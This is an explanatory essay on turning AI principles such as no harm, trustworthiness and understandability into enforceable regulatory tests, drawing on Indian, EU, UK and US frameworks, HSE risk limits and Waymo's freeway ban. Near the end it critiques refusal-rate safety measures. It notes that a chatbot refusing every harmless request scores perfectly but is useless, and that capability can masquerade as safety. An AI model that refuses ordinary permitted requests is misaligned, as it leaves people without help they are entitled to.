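# From AI principles to regulatory tests: why goals such as no harm, trustworthiness and understandability are hard to enforce

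## What the goals say and what a regulatory test needs

AI principles are short statements of what artificial intelligence should be or do, for example that it should be safe, fair, trustworthy and understandable. Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and international bodies have published many such lists, most of them similar. The principles are goals stated in general terms, with no measure or pass mark. Before a regulator can refuse a product, order a repair or fine a company, someone has to decide what to check, how to check it, which result counts as failing and what follows from failure. Making these decisions is called operationalising a principle. India's recent guidelines show how much of this work can remain after a government has chosen its goals.

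### India's guidelines

On 5 November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the India AI Governance Guidelines, a national framework for the companies and public bodies that build or use AI. At the launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", according to the official announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The motto is Sood's own and is not one of the guidelines' seven principles, or sutras. The drafting committee (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025) adapted these principles from a central bank report on AI in finance: Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience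 and Sustainability.

The principle closest to the motto is the safety principle, under which designers should build in safeguards to "minimise risks of harm". This is a weaker demand than doing no harm. Under another principle, Innovation over Restraint, responsible innovation should come before "cautionary restraint", all else being equal. A regulator could therefore cite the motto to hold back a product with uncertain harms, or cite Innovation over Restraint to allow it.

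Understandable by Design is more detailed. It requires an AI system to have clear explanations and disclosures, so that users and regulators can understand how it works, what it means for the user and what outcomes the organisation deploying it intends. This requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible".

The committee left enforcement with India's existing sector regulators, so the Reserve Bank of India, for example, would apply the framework in finance. It proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy and an expert committee to advise the group, and gave the country's AI Safety Institute the work of testing systems and drafting standards. In December 2025 a minister told parliament that the guidelines rely on existing laws and introduce no new statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The Press Information Bureau titled the statement *India AI Governance Guidelines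 do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), but the committee had listed a framework for classifying AI risks among the tasks still to do, so "high-risk" had no settled definition.

Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, called the document "light on details", especially on accountability and liability. Sinha found one exception, deepfakes, where the government was also amending its internet rules to require platforms to label AI-generated material. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, objected to the reliance on voluntary measures and noted that the text does not cover complaint procedures or remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

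The committee chose restraint because it believed that voluntary measures suit a young industry and that experience with them can supply the evidence for binding rules later. That sequence is defensible, but for now a sector regulator who wants to enforce Understandable by Design has to invent the test.

### How far the agreement reaches

India's list closely resembles earlier ones. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The standard, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. According to *AI Watch*, a tracker by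 the law firm White & Case, 46 governments had adopted it by July 2021. The United Kingdom's five principles cover many of the same topics.

An OECD recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, and its wording is open to interpretation. Developers should give plain information about what led to an output "where feasible and useful", and systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. When ministers revised the text in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing "undue harm", but they did not specify how much harm is "undue".

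In a 2019 review, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each. No principle appeared in all 84. The review predates today's chatbots and most AI laws, but its finding that documents often meant different things by the same word still holds. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, cites transparency as an example of this variation.

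### The European Union's attempt at a checklist

The European Union went furthest in the early efforts to make such words concrete. In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members included ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers and trade unionists. The group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, began from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people should be able to find out what a system does and why.

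The group derived seven requirements from these: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. It then wrote questions for each requirement and tested them in a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) puts the number of participants at over 350. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

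For example, the principle of explicability fed into the transparency requirement, which the group divided into traceability, explainability and communication. Under explainability, the group asked whether the company explained the system's decisions to users and whether it continuously surveys users to see if they understand those decisions.

The second question comes close to a measurement, because an official could ask to see a survey of users. But the group did not specify what to ask, whom to survey or how many people must understand. The questions also fall short of a test because they have no pass mark, and a company that answers "no" to both has completed the list as fully as one that answers "yes".

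The questions are also narrower than the group's introduction to them. The group wrote there that the people "directly and indirectly affected" must, as far as possible, understand a decision, but the questions mention only users. When a bank uses AI to screen loans, the user may be the bank's clerk, while the person affected is the applicant. The bank could then answer both questions truthfully without having spoken to any applicants.

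Elsewhere the list leaves the hard choices to the company. Under safety, the question is whether the company defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use. Under fairness, it is whether the company considered other definitions before choosing its own, and whether it has metrics for the one it chose. These are good questions for an engineering team but awkward for a regulator, because two companies can choose different definitions, measure themselves against them and both report success.

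The group intended the list as a self-assessment tool to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and said it did not guarantee that a system assessed with it would meet the seven requirements. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that the list was not mandatory and that no certification scheme existed for companies to show that they followed it.

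### The six parts of a regulatory test

A regulatory test has six parts: the thing under test, the property of interest, the method of measurement, the pass mark, the evidence the regulator will accept, and the consequence of failing. For example, regulators have specified all six for the limit on exhaust fumes from new cars.

The principle behind the EU's nitrogen oxide test for cars is clean air. The thing under test is a type of car, represented by a sample vehicle. The property is the amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that irritate the lungs, in the exhaust. To measure it, technicians run the car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, collect the exhaust and divide the mass of nitrogen oxides by the distance driven. The threshold for a diesel car under the Euro 6 standard is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The evidence is a test report that the manufacturer submits to a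 national approval authority. If the car fails, the authority refuses approval and the manufacturer cannot sell that type.

Legislators had to choose and defend the limit of 80 milligrams, because the goal of clean air does not imply a particular number. The previous standard, Euro 5, allowed diesel cars 180 milligrams, and legislators lowered the limit after weighing health against cost and engineering. Once they had settled on a number, a manufacturer, an official and a judge could all interpret a test result in the same way.

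A test can have all six parts and still be a poor one. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Critics could point to the method of measurement as the fault because it was explicit. The EU has since added tests on the open road.

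### "Understandable" put through the six parts

The table sets India's principle and the explainability questions of the European list against the same six parts.

| Part | India: Understandable by Design | EU: assessment list |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under test | AI systems in general; no rule for versions or updates | Whichever system the company chooses to assess |
| Property | Clear explanations and disclosures; in the glossary, the ease with which users comprehend the system | Whether users received an explanation and understand the decisions |
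| Measurement | Blank | A survey of users, with no set questions or sample |
| Pass mark | Blank | Blank |
| Evidence | Voluntary transparency reports, which concern risks of harm | The company's own answers |
| Consequence of failing | Blank, unless the system also breaks an existing law | Blank |

Even the filled-in boxes are less complete than they look. The Indian text, for example, defines the property to be tested, understandability, in two ways. In the body it depends on what a company publishes, and in the glossary it depends on what users comprehend. An official could check the first by reading documents, but would need to question people to check the second. A lender could meet the first and fail the second by publishing forty accurate pages that no borrower can follow. The principle also names two audiences, users and regulators, and an explanation that satisfies a bank examiner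 may be useless to a borrower.

A finding that users understand an AI system may no longer apply after the system changes. Carmakers mostly avoid this problem because cars of one type leave the factory nearly identical, whereas a developer may retrain an AI system overnight. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the developer retrains the model for a month, adds fairness constraints and alters the explanations, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. The developer maintains that it is the same system, but many of the clinicians think it needs a fresh assessment. EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Ferrario argues that it lacks an internal criterion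 for deciding whether evidence about one version holds for another when the two exist side by side. India's guidelines have no rule for either situation.

The goals specify the pass mark least of all the things a test needs, and the phrase "to the extent technically feasible" makes it harder to set one. The phrase has a sound reason, since developers cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. The Expert Group also accepted this and suggested fallbacks for such "blackboxes", including records that an auditor can trace. But without a minimum requirement, the phrase gives the widest exemption to the companies whose systems are hardest to explain, and neither text specifies who judges what is feasible.

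A regulatory test for understandability would need a rule roughly like the following, which is invented for illustration. Each year, a lender must interview 200 randomly chosen applicants whom its current model turned down, and at least 160 of them must be able to name the main reason for the refusal. An outside auditor must certify the results, and a lender that falls short must stop using the model until it passes. People could dispute every part of this rule, including why the threshold is 160 and why applicants should know the main reason for the refusal rather than what they could do to get a different answer. They can put off these disagreements as long as the goal is only that the model be "understandable".

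The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to draft standards together with metrics and testing methods, so it recognised the gap. But the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from February of that year, lists common standards as a medium-term task. It gives content authentication, data integrity, fairness and cybersecurity as examples, but not understandability.

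### Whether agreement on words is worth having

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the general case against relying on such agreement in a 2019 paper, *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Mittelstadt noted that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which doctors do manage to apply, but argued that medicine has four things AI development lacks: a shared aim, the patient's health, with duties owed to the patient; a long professional history of working out what good conduct means; tested methods for turning principles into practice; and accountability, since doctors who violate the norms can face a court or lose the right to practise. Without these supports, Mittelstadt argued, a consensus on words like "fairness" may only hide political and moral disagreement, which returns when someone has to apply the word to a case.

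Stix notes that more than 81 per cent of the documents in one 2020 analysis contained recommendations on safety and security, yet people and societies differ over how safe is safe enough. Computer scientists also use legal terms for fairness without meaning what lawyers mean by them. According to Stix, people therefore appear to agree when they draft principles but have trouble implementing them.

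Stix nevertheless defends principles, largely by pointing to the Expert Group. Its seven requirements formed the basis of the obligations for high-risk systems that the Commission proposed in 2020, on the way to the EU's AI Act. Shared principles can thus determine which headings a later law will have and give people who want a rule something to cite. Stix coordinated the Expert Group while writing the paper, and so had an inside view of this and perhaps a stake in it. The paper also acknowledges that policy changes directly traceable to a set of AI principles were "few and far between", though most of the principles were then less than two years old.

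The two positions can be reconciled. Mittelstadt's point is about what a principle means, and the European case does not refute it, because the seven headings reached the Commission's proposal without pass-fail thresholds that legislators could copy. The case does show that an agreed heading can put pressure on someone to define it later, but only if a law or a regulator with a deadline requires a definition. The EU later passed such a law. India's government has told parliament that it does not need one at this stage, so each sector regulator can define "understandable" for itself or leave it undefined.

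## Defining harm and how much risk is acceptable

Taken literally, "do no harm" would rule out hospitals, cars and vaccines, because anything that millions of people use will injure some of them. Regulators therefore need a narrower rule for AI systems. They have to decide which harms count and to whom, what to compare the system with, whether benefits can offset injuries, and how likely or severe an injury must be before it matters.

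Official definitions don't settle what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Rough (2026) writes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that the UK government has described AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms". These are different standards, since a company that halves the injuries it causes has mitigated harm without preventing it. Rough adds that people still disagree about what AI's risks are and how likely they are.

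### A chatbot judged by three rules

Suppose a health service replaces its telephone advice line with a medical chatbot (the figures here are invented). The chatbot handles 10 million consultations a year, one per user, and causes serious harm in 2 of every 100,000, or 200 people. The nurses and doctors who used to take the calls caused serious harm in 5 of every 100,000, or 500 people. Half a million of the users speak a minority language that the chatbot handles badly. It seriously harms 8 of every 100,000 of them, or 40 people, whereas the nurses and doctors would have harmed 25.

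| Rule | What the regulator compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | 200 people harmed, against a limit of zero | Fails |
| Better than the alternative | 200 people harmed, against 500 | Passes |
| No group worse off | 40 minority-language users harmed, against 25 | Fails |

The human service also fails the first rule, and by a wider margin. A regulator who applied that rule only to the chatbot would send 10 million people back to a service that harms 300 more of them each year than the chatbot does.

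The "better than the alternative" rule avoids that result by adding up the harm to everyone. The chatbot harms 315 fewer people than the staff would have outside the minority-language group (160 instead of 475), but 15 more inside it. Under this rule, the reduction outweighs the increase, so the developer has no reason to fix how the chatbot handles the minority language.

The third rule protects those 15 people, but someone has to choose which groups it covers. Users also differ by age, sex, illness and region, and an official who checks enough combinations will find some small group that did worse, perhaps by chance. The developer could also satisfy the rule by no longer offering the chatbot to minority-language speakers, which helps them only if the human service still exists.

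### What the rules take for granted

All three results depend on what "serious harm" includes. If the health service counts only deaths and hospital admissions, it will not count a chatbot revealing a patient's HIV status to an employer. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concentrates on damage to equality, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, which accident statistics miss. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. A regulator can count such cases, but has no common unit for adding them to deaths.

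The baseline matters as much as the definition. The table compares the chatbot with a human service, but the old advice line may have had no clinician who spoke the minority language. If 20 in every 100,000 of these users would have come to serious harm without any advice, that is 100 people, so the chatbot's 40 is a large improvement. The chatbot would then pass the third rule on the same records. The baseline can also become stricter. Once a rival chatbot harms only 1 user in 100,000, a regulator may doubt whether beating the old advice line is still good enough.

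The rate of harm can also fall while the number of people harmed rises. Chatbots are cheap, so use might triple to 30 million consultations. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, the chatbot would then harm 600 people, more than the staff did. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra callers would otherwise have done, and the chatbot's own records don't include that information.

Letting benefits offset harms can also shift injuries from some people to others. The 200 people whom the chatbot injures need not be among the 500 whom the staff would have injured. Perhaps 150 of the 200 would have been fine with a nurse. A regulator who approves the chatbot accepts injuries to those 150, without their consent, in exchange for sparing 450 others.

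How much risk people accept depends heavily on the setting. An Open University course divides about 100,000 British deaths from smoking a year by 12 million smokers, which gives a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 120 that some smokers accept. The same rate among the country's 2.9 million rail season-ticket holders would mean more than 24,000 deaths a year, which no government would allow. Because smokers choose their risk while passengers trust someone else to control theirs, a regulator cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable from the probability and severity of the harm alone.

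### How British safety law sets a limit

Regulators of factories, mines and nuclear plants faced these questions long before AI. The main British answer is the duty on employers, under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. It held that the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 Act, the burden of proof is on the employer.

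The duty sets no upper limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, added one after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power, and wrote that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE then defined three regions of risk, as it recounts in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its advice on sites with major accident hazards. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which in practice is the same standard as the statutory duty.

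The numbers are in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the nuclear approach to other industries in 2001. They refer to one person's risk of death in a year:

| Who faces the risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Members of the public on whom someone imposes the risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit is stricter for the public, who are more like the rail passenger than the smoker, because workers have some choice about their job and are paid for it. For disasters, HSE added that an accident killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE treats all these figures as guidelines, not legal limits.

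The invented chatbot shows how the method differs from the three rules. HSE wrote its figures for industrial hazards, so applying them to a chatbot is only an illustration. The calculation also treats every serious harm as a death. With one consultation a year, the average user's risk is 1 in 50,000 and a minority-language speaker's is 1 in 12,500, both in the middle region. If minority-language speakers used the chatbot twice a year, their risk would rise to 1 in 6,250 and exceed the limit for the public.

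In the middle region the operator has to show that it has taken every reasonable precaution. An obvious one is to pass minority-language speakers to human staff, which would avoid 15 deaths a year. If a human consultation costs £20 more, doing this for all 500,000 consultations would cost £10 million. In its 2001 document, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in the prices of the time, so the benefit is at least £15 million and the health service must pay. If the extra cost were £400 a consultation, the total would be £200 million, about thirteen times the benefit, and the service could argue that this was grossly disproportionate. HSE has not fixed one ratio that counts as "gross", so deciding still requires judgement.

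Under this method, a regulator can accept that the chatbot is better than the old advice line and saves lives on average, and still order the hand-over to staff.

### What AI lacks

HSE could write its figures because employers must report deaths at work. From those reports, it could calculate that about 1 construction worker in 17,000 died in an accident each year in the late 1990s. Few AI products have comparable records. When a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice, they may arrive at hospital days later with what looks like an ordinary illness, and no one records the chatbot's part in it.

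The records also have to apply to the system people will use in the future. A chemical plant changes slowly, and its operator assesses major changes before making them. But an injury rate from one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next, as with Ferrario's retrained hospital system.

HSE also keeps the duty manageable by expecting employers to consider only hazards that are "a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm". A boiler's operator can list the ways it might explode, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model because its users decide what it is for. Its developer could therefore call many injuries unforeseeable.

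Much day-to-day enforcement involves no calculation. Inspectors check whether a site follows established good practice, such as fitting a guard on a saw, and ask why if it doesn't. For AI, good practice is still new and changes with the models. It is also harder to tell who is responsible. A factory usually has one operator, but an AI product may have a developer and several companies that deploy it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the deployers.

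These are differences of degree. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that HSE meant the three regions to apply to threats "whether or not they are quantifiable", including poorly understood ones. A regulator without a reliable death rate could still ask a developer why it had left out a safeguard that its competitors use. The method should work best for AI with one job and a visible record of injuries, such as a driverless car, and worst for a general-purpose model, whose uses and injuries are both hard to trace.

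### How AI laws word the limit

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is the closest AI equivalent to the British approach. It will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers will have to reduce these risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and take further measures until the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is "judged to be acceptable".

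The sentence leaves out who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but it sets no figure for either. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which they also choose unless a technical standard supplies them.

As worded, "technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonably practicable", because it leaves out cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information, and that word may allow providers to consider cost after all. The article does not mention benefits, and it gives no clear answer on the invented chatbot. The provider must consider the effect on children and other vulnerable groups, but could argue that 8 serious harms per 100,000 is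 acceptable because the old service harmed 5. Article 9 sets no numerical limit that an official who disagreed could cite.

American states have written numbers into their laws, but for a different purpose. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a California Assembly analysis of the final bill, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier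 AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists the exclusions, including harm from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The figure of 50 was a late choice, as the bill's threshold was still 100 deaths in July 2025, according to an earlier California Assembly (2025) analysis. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, that June, with a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. The governor signed it in December after agreeing on amendments that brought the text closer to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which mirrors the other two laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It covers models that were trained with massive computing power and bring in more than $500 million a year.

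California's threshold describes an accident about as large as the one in HSE's figure for disasters, but HSE also specified how often such an accident may happen. California's law uses only the words "foreseeable and material". One developer could estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and both could call the risk immaterial, or both could call it material.

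The threshold also serves a different purpose from HSE's. It determines which dangers a developer must write about and report on, but does not require the developer to withhold a model whose risk exceeds it. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use themselves. This discloses how much risk each company considers acceptable, but the law leaves that decision to the company.

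The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a reasonable first step, since regulators can hardly set a limit before they know what developers measure. But a developer could comply fully by publishing a threshold that most of the public would reject.

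The wording also excludes harm spread across many small incidents. The invented chatbot injures 200 people a year, four times California's number, but in 200 separate incidents, and bad medical advice is not among the listed acts. Even if the chatbot ran on a frontier model, none of its injuries would count towards a catastrophe. The state laws therefore do not cover most of the harms that a health regulator or an anti-discrimination body would worry about, and were not meant to.

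### The gap that the Commons committee put first

Britain has no equivalent law for frontier models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed practices that developers might adopt. One was to specify in advance "risk thresholds" that limit the level of acceptable risk. The government let the companies choose the thresholds.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government to define both. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide which risks society should accept.

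The order makes sense because several of the other nine gaps are hard to close without closing the first. For example, the committee wants evidence of safety before release and powers to restrict or halt a model, but officials would still need to know how much risk justifies using those powers. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has the same difficulty. The committee points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. Even if their measurements matched, they could disagree about whether the measured risk is acceptable.

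The committee also suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Without a definition, the duty would give "do no harm" legal force but leave a court to decide what it meant. The 1974 Act avoided this with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", backed by case law and later by HSE's figures. A duty for AI would need a similar qualifier.

Ministers may struggle to keep such definitions up to date, and the committee itself wants regulation to become more flexible. HSE's experience suggests a way to reduce the need for updates. Its figures refer to a person's chance of dying, whatever machine is responsible, so they did not need rewriting for each new chemical process. A government could likewise set a tolerable risk of death or serious injury from AI once and leave specialists to decide how to estimate it. This would not help with harms to privacy or equality, which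 cannot be measured in the same way, or with unprecedented catastrophes, whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence.

Layfield's reasoning in 1986 supports the committee on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can estimate how many people a power station may kill, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how many deaths the electricity is worth. The same holds for AI developers, and they have a financial interest in the decision.

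### Waymo and the California freeways

In the same month, a regulator in California had to decide whether a working AI system was safe enough. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and can show a better safety record than most AI companies. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

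A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, had a similar result. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo therefore meets the "better than the alternative" rule by a wide margin.

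On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes a DMV statement that called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

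Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company changed its software and resumed the rides in late July. The DMV stressed that the November incidents had happened despite these corrections.

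The average could not settle the matter, partly because most of the 270 million miles behind it were probably not driven on California freeways, where Waymo carried passengers only from November 2025 until May. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies widely between cities. In the insurers' study, its crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

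The average also reflects older software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and programs change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. HSE's method has the same problem with unstable systems, and it arises here even though injuries involving Waymo's cars are unusually easy to count.

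The DMV's statement referred to the construction workers in the closures. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but road crews, unlike pedestrians at a city crossing, rely on cones to keep traffic out. To apply the rule "no group worse off", the DMV would need a separate figure for road workers, which an average over all injury crashes does not provide.

The DMV acted on conduct instead of injuries. This helps when the feared accident is rare and severe, because the injury rate rises only after someone has been hit. Waymo's cars also share software, so several can make the same mistake. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may not, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure.

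Because of the decision, some passengers will now take the freeway in human-driven cars, and more of them will be injured if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways. Human drivers enter work zones too, and the DMV's statement did not compare them with Waymo. But the restriction seems proportionate, because the evidence for Waymo's advantage was weakest on the roads the DMV closed to it, and the company can still operate on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

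Reimer considers human drivers a reasonable baseline to begin with but thinks robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. Whether Waymo meets that standard depends on which injuries one counts. Its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes makes it between five and six times safer than human drivers, short of the 90 per cent reduction needed for a single order of magnitude. Its 95 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes exceeds that threshold.

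To return to the freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can "safely detect and respond to" construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not announced a timetable, and its published condition does not specify a permitted failure rate.

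## Measuring trustworthiness

The DMV asked Waymo for evidence about a few specific abilities, such as detecting a construction zone. A regulator checking whether an AI system is "trustworthy" has a vaguer task, because the word covers several properties. Engineers measure these properties in different ways, and improving one can make another worse.

### The parts of trustworthiness

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, published a widely used breakdown in January 2023. In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

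- valid and reliable: it does what its makers intended, and keeps doing so
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from faults
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about it, and someone answers for its results
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how it works and what its output means
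- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's information and their freedom from intrusion
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the European Expert Group lists seven requirements, but the two lists differ. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics and notes that the importance of each characteristic varies with the setting. It does not set a minimum score for any of them.

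One component can improve one characteristic of trustworthiness and harm another. *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a recommender system, which suggests films or products. It may make a service more robust because its suggestions are consistent, but also more biased because it relies too heavily on popular items.

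Privacy and accuracy conflict in a way that engineers can calculate. A standard protection is differential privacy, in which a programmer adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Formally, a procedure A provides privacy at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

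Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. When a hospital publishes a count of patients, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, which is 14 patients if ε is 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 20,000 diabetics across a city, but it makes a count of 20 diabetics who speak a minority language almost useless. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov similarly found in 2019 that training models with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups that were scarce in the training data. Stronger privacy can therefore reduce both accuracy and fairness.

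A regulator who wants one trustworthiness score has to decide how much each characteristic counts. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for two medical chatbots.

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness | Total with equal weights | Total if accuracy counts for 80% and the others for 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 89 |
| Chatbot B | 85 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |

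B scores higher when the weights are equal, and A scores higher when accuracy gets most of the weight. More testing cannot settle which weights are right, because that depends on how much privacy people should give up for better advice. If an official publishes only the total score, readers cannot see how the official made that tradeoff.

A total score also lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. Vehicle inspectors avoid this by testing brakes and exhaust separately, so a car with good brakes can still fail because of its exhaust. A regulator could likewise set a minimum score for each characteristic. If the minimum were 65, chatbot A would fail on privacy however accurate it was. Choosing the minimums still takes judgement, but a company can see which one it missed, and critics can dispute a specific minimum.

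### Whether a score captures the idea

Each characteristic needs its own measure, and even a precise measure can capture the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to test intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a measurement captures the intended idea.

The refusal rate is a common AI safety measure with this problem. Testers send a chatbot a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. They want to know whether the chatbot is harmless, and they can check in several ways whether the refusal rate measures harmlessness.

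Content validity is about how fully a test covers the concept it is meant to measure. A list with 200 requests about weapons and none about stalking or self-harm covers only part of what people mean by harm. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same concept to agree. If the chatbot with the highest refusal rate is also the one that skilled attackers break most easily, at least one measure is misleading.

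Discriminant validity requires that the score does not simply track something else. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request, including harmless ones, gets a perfect refusal rate but is useless. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) also found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one.

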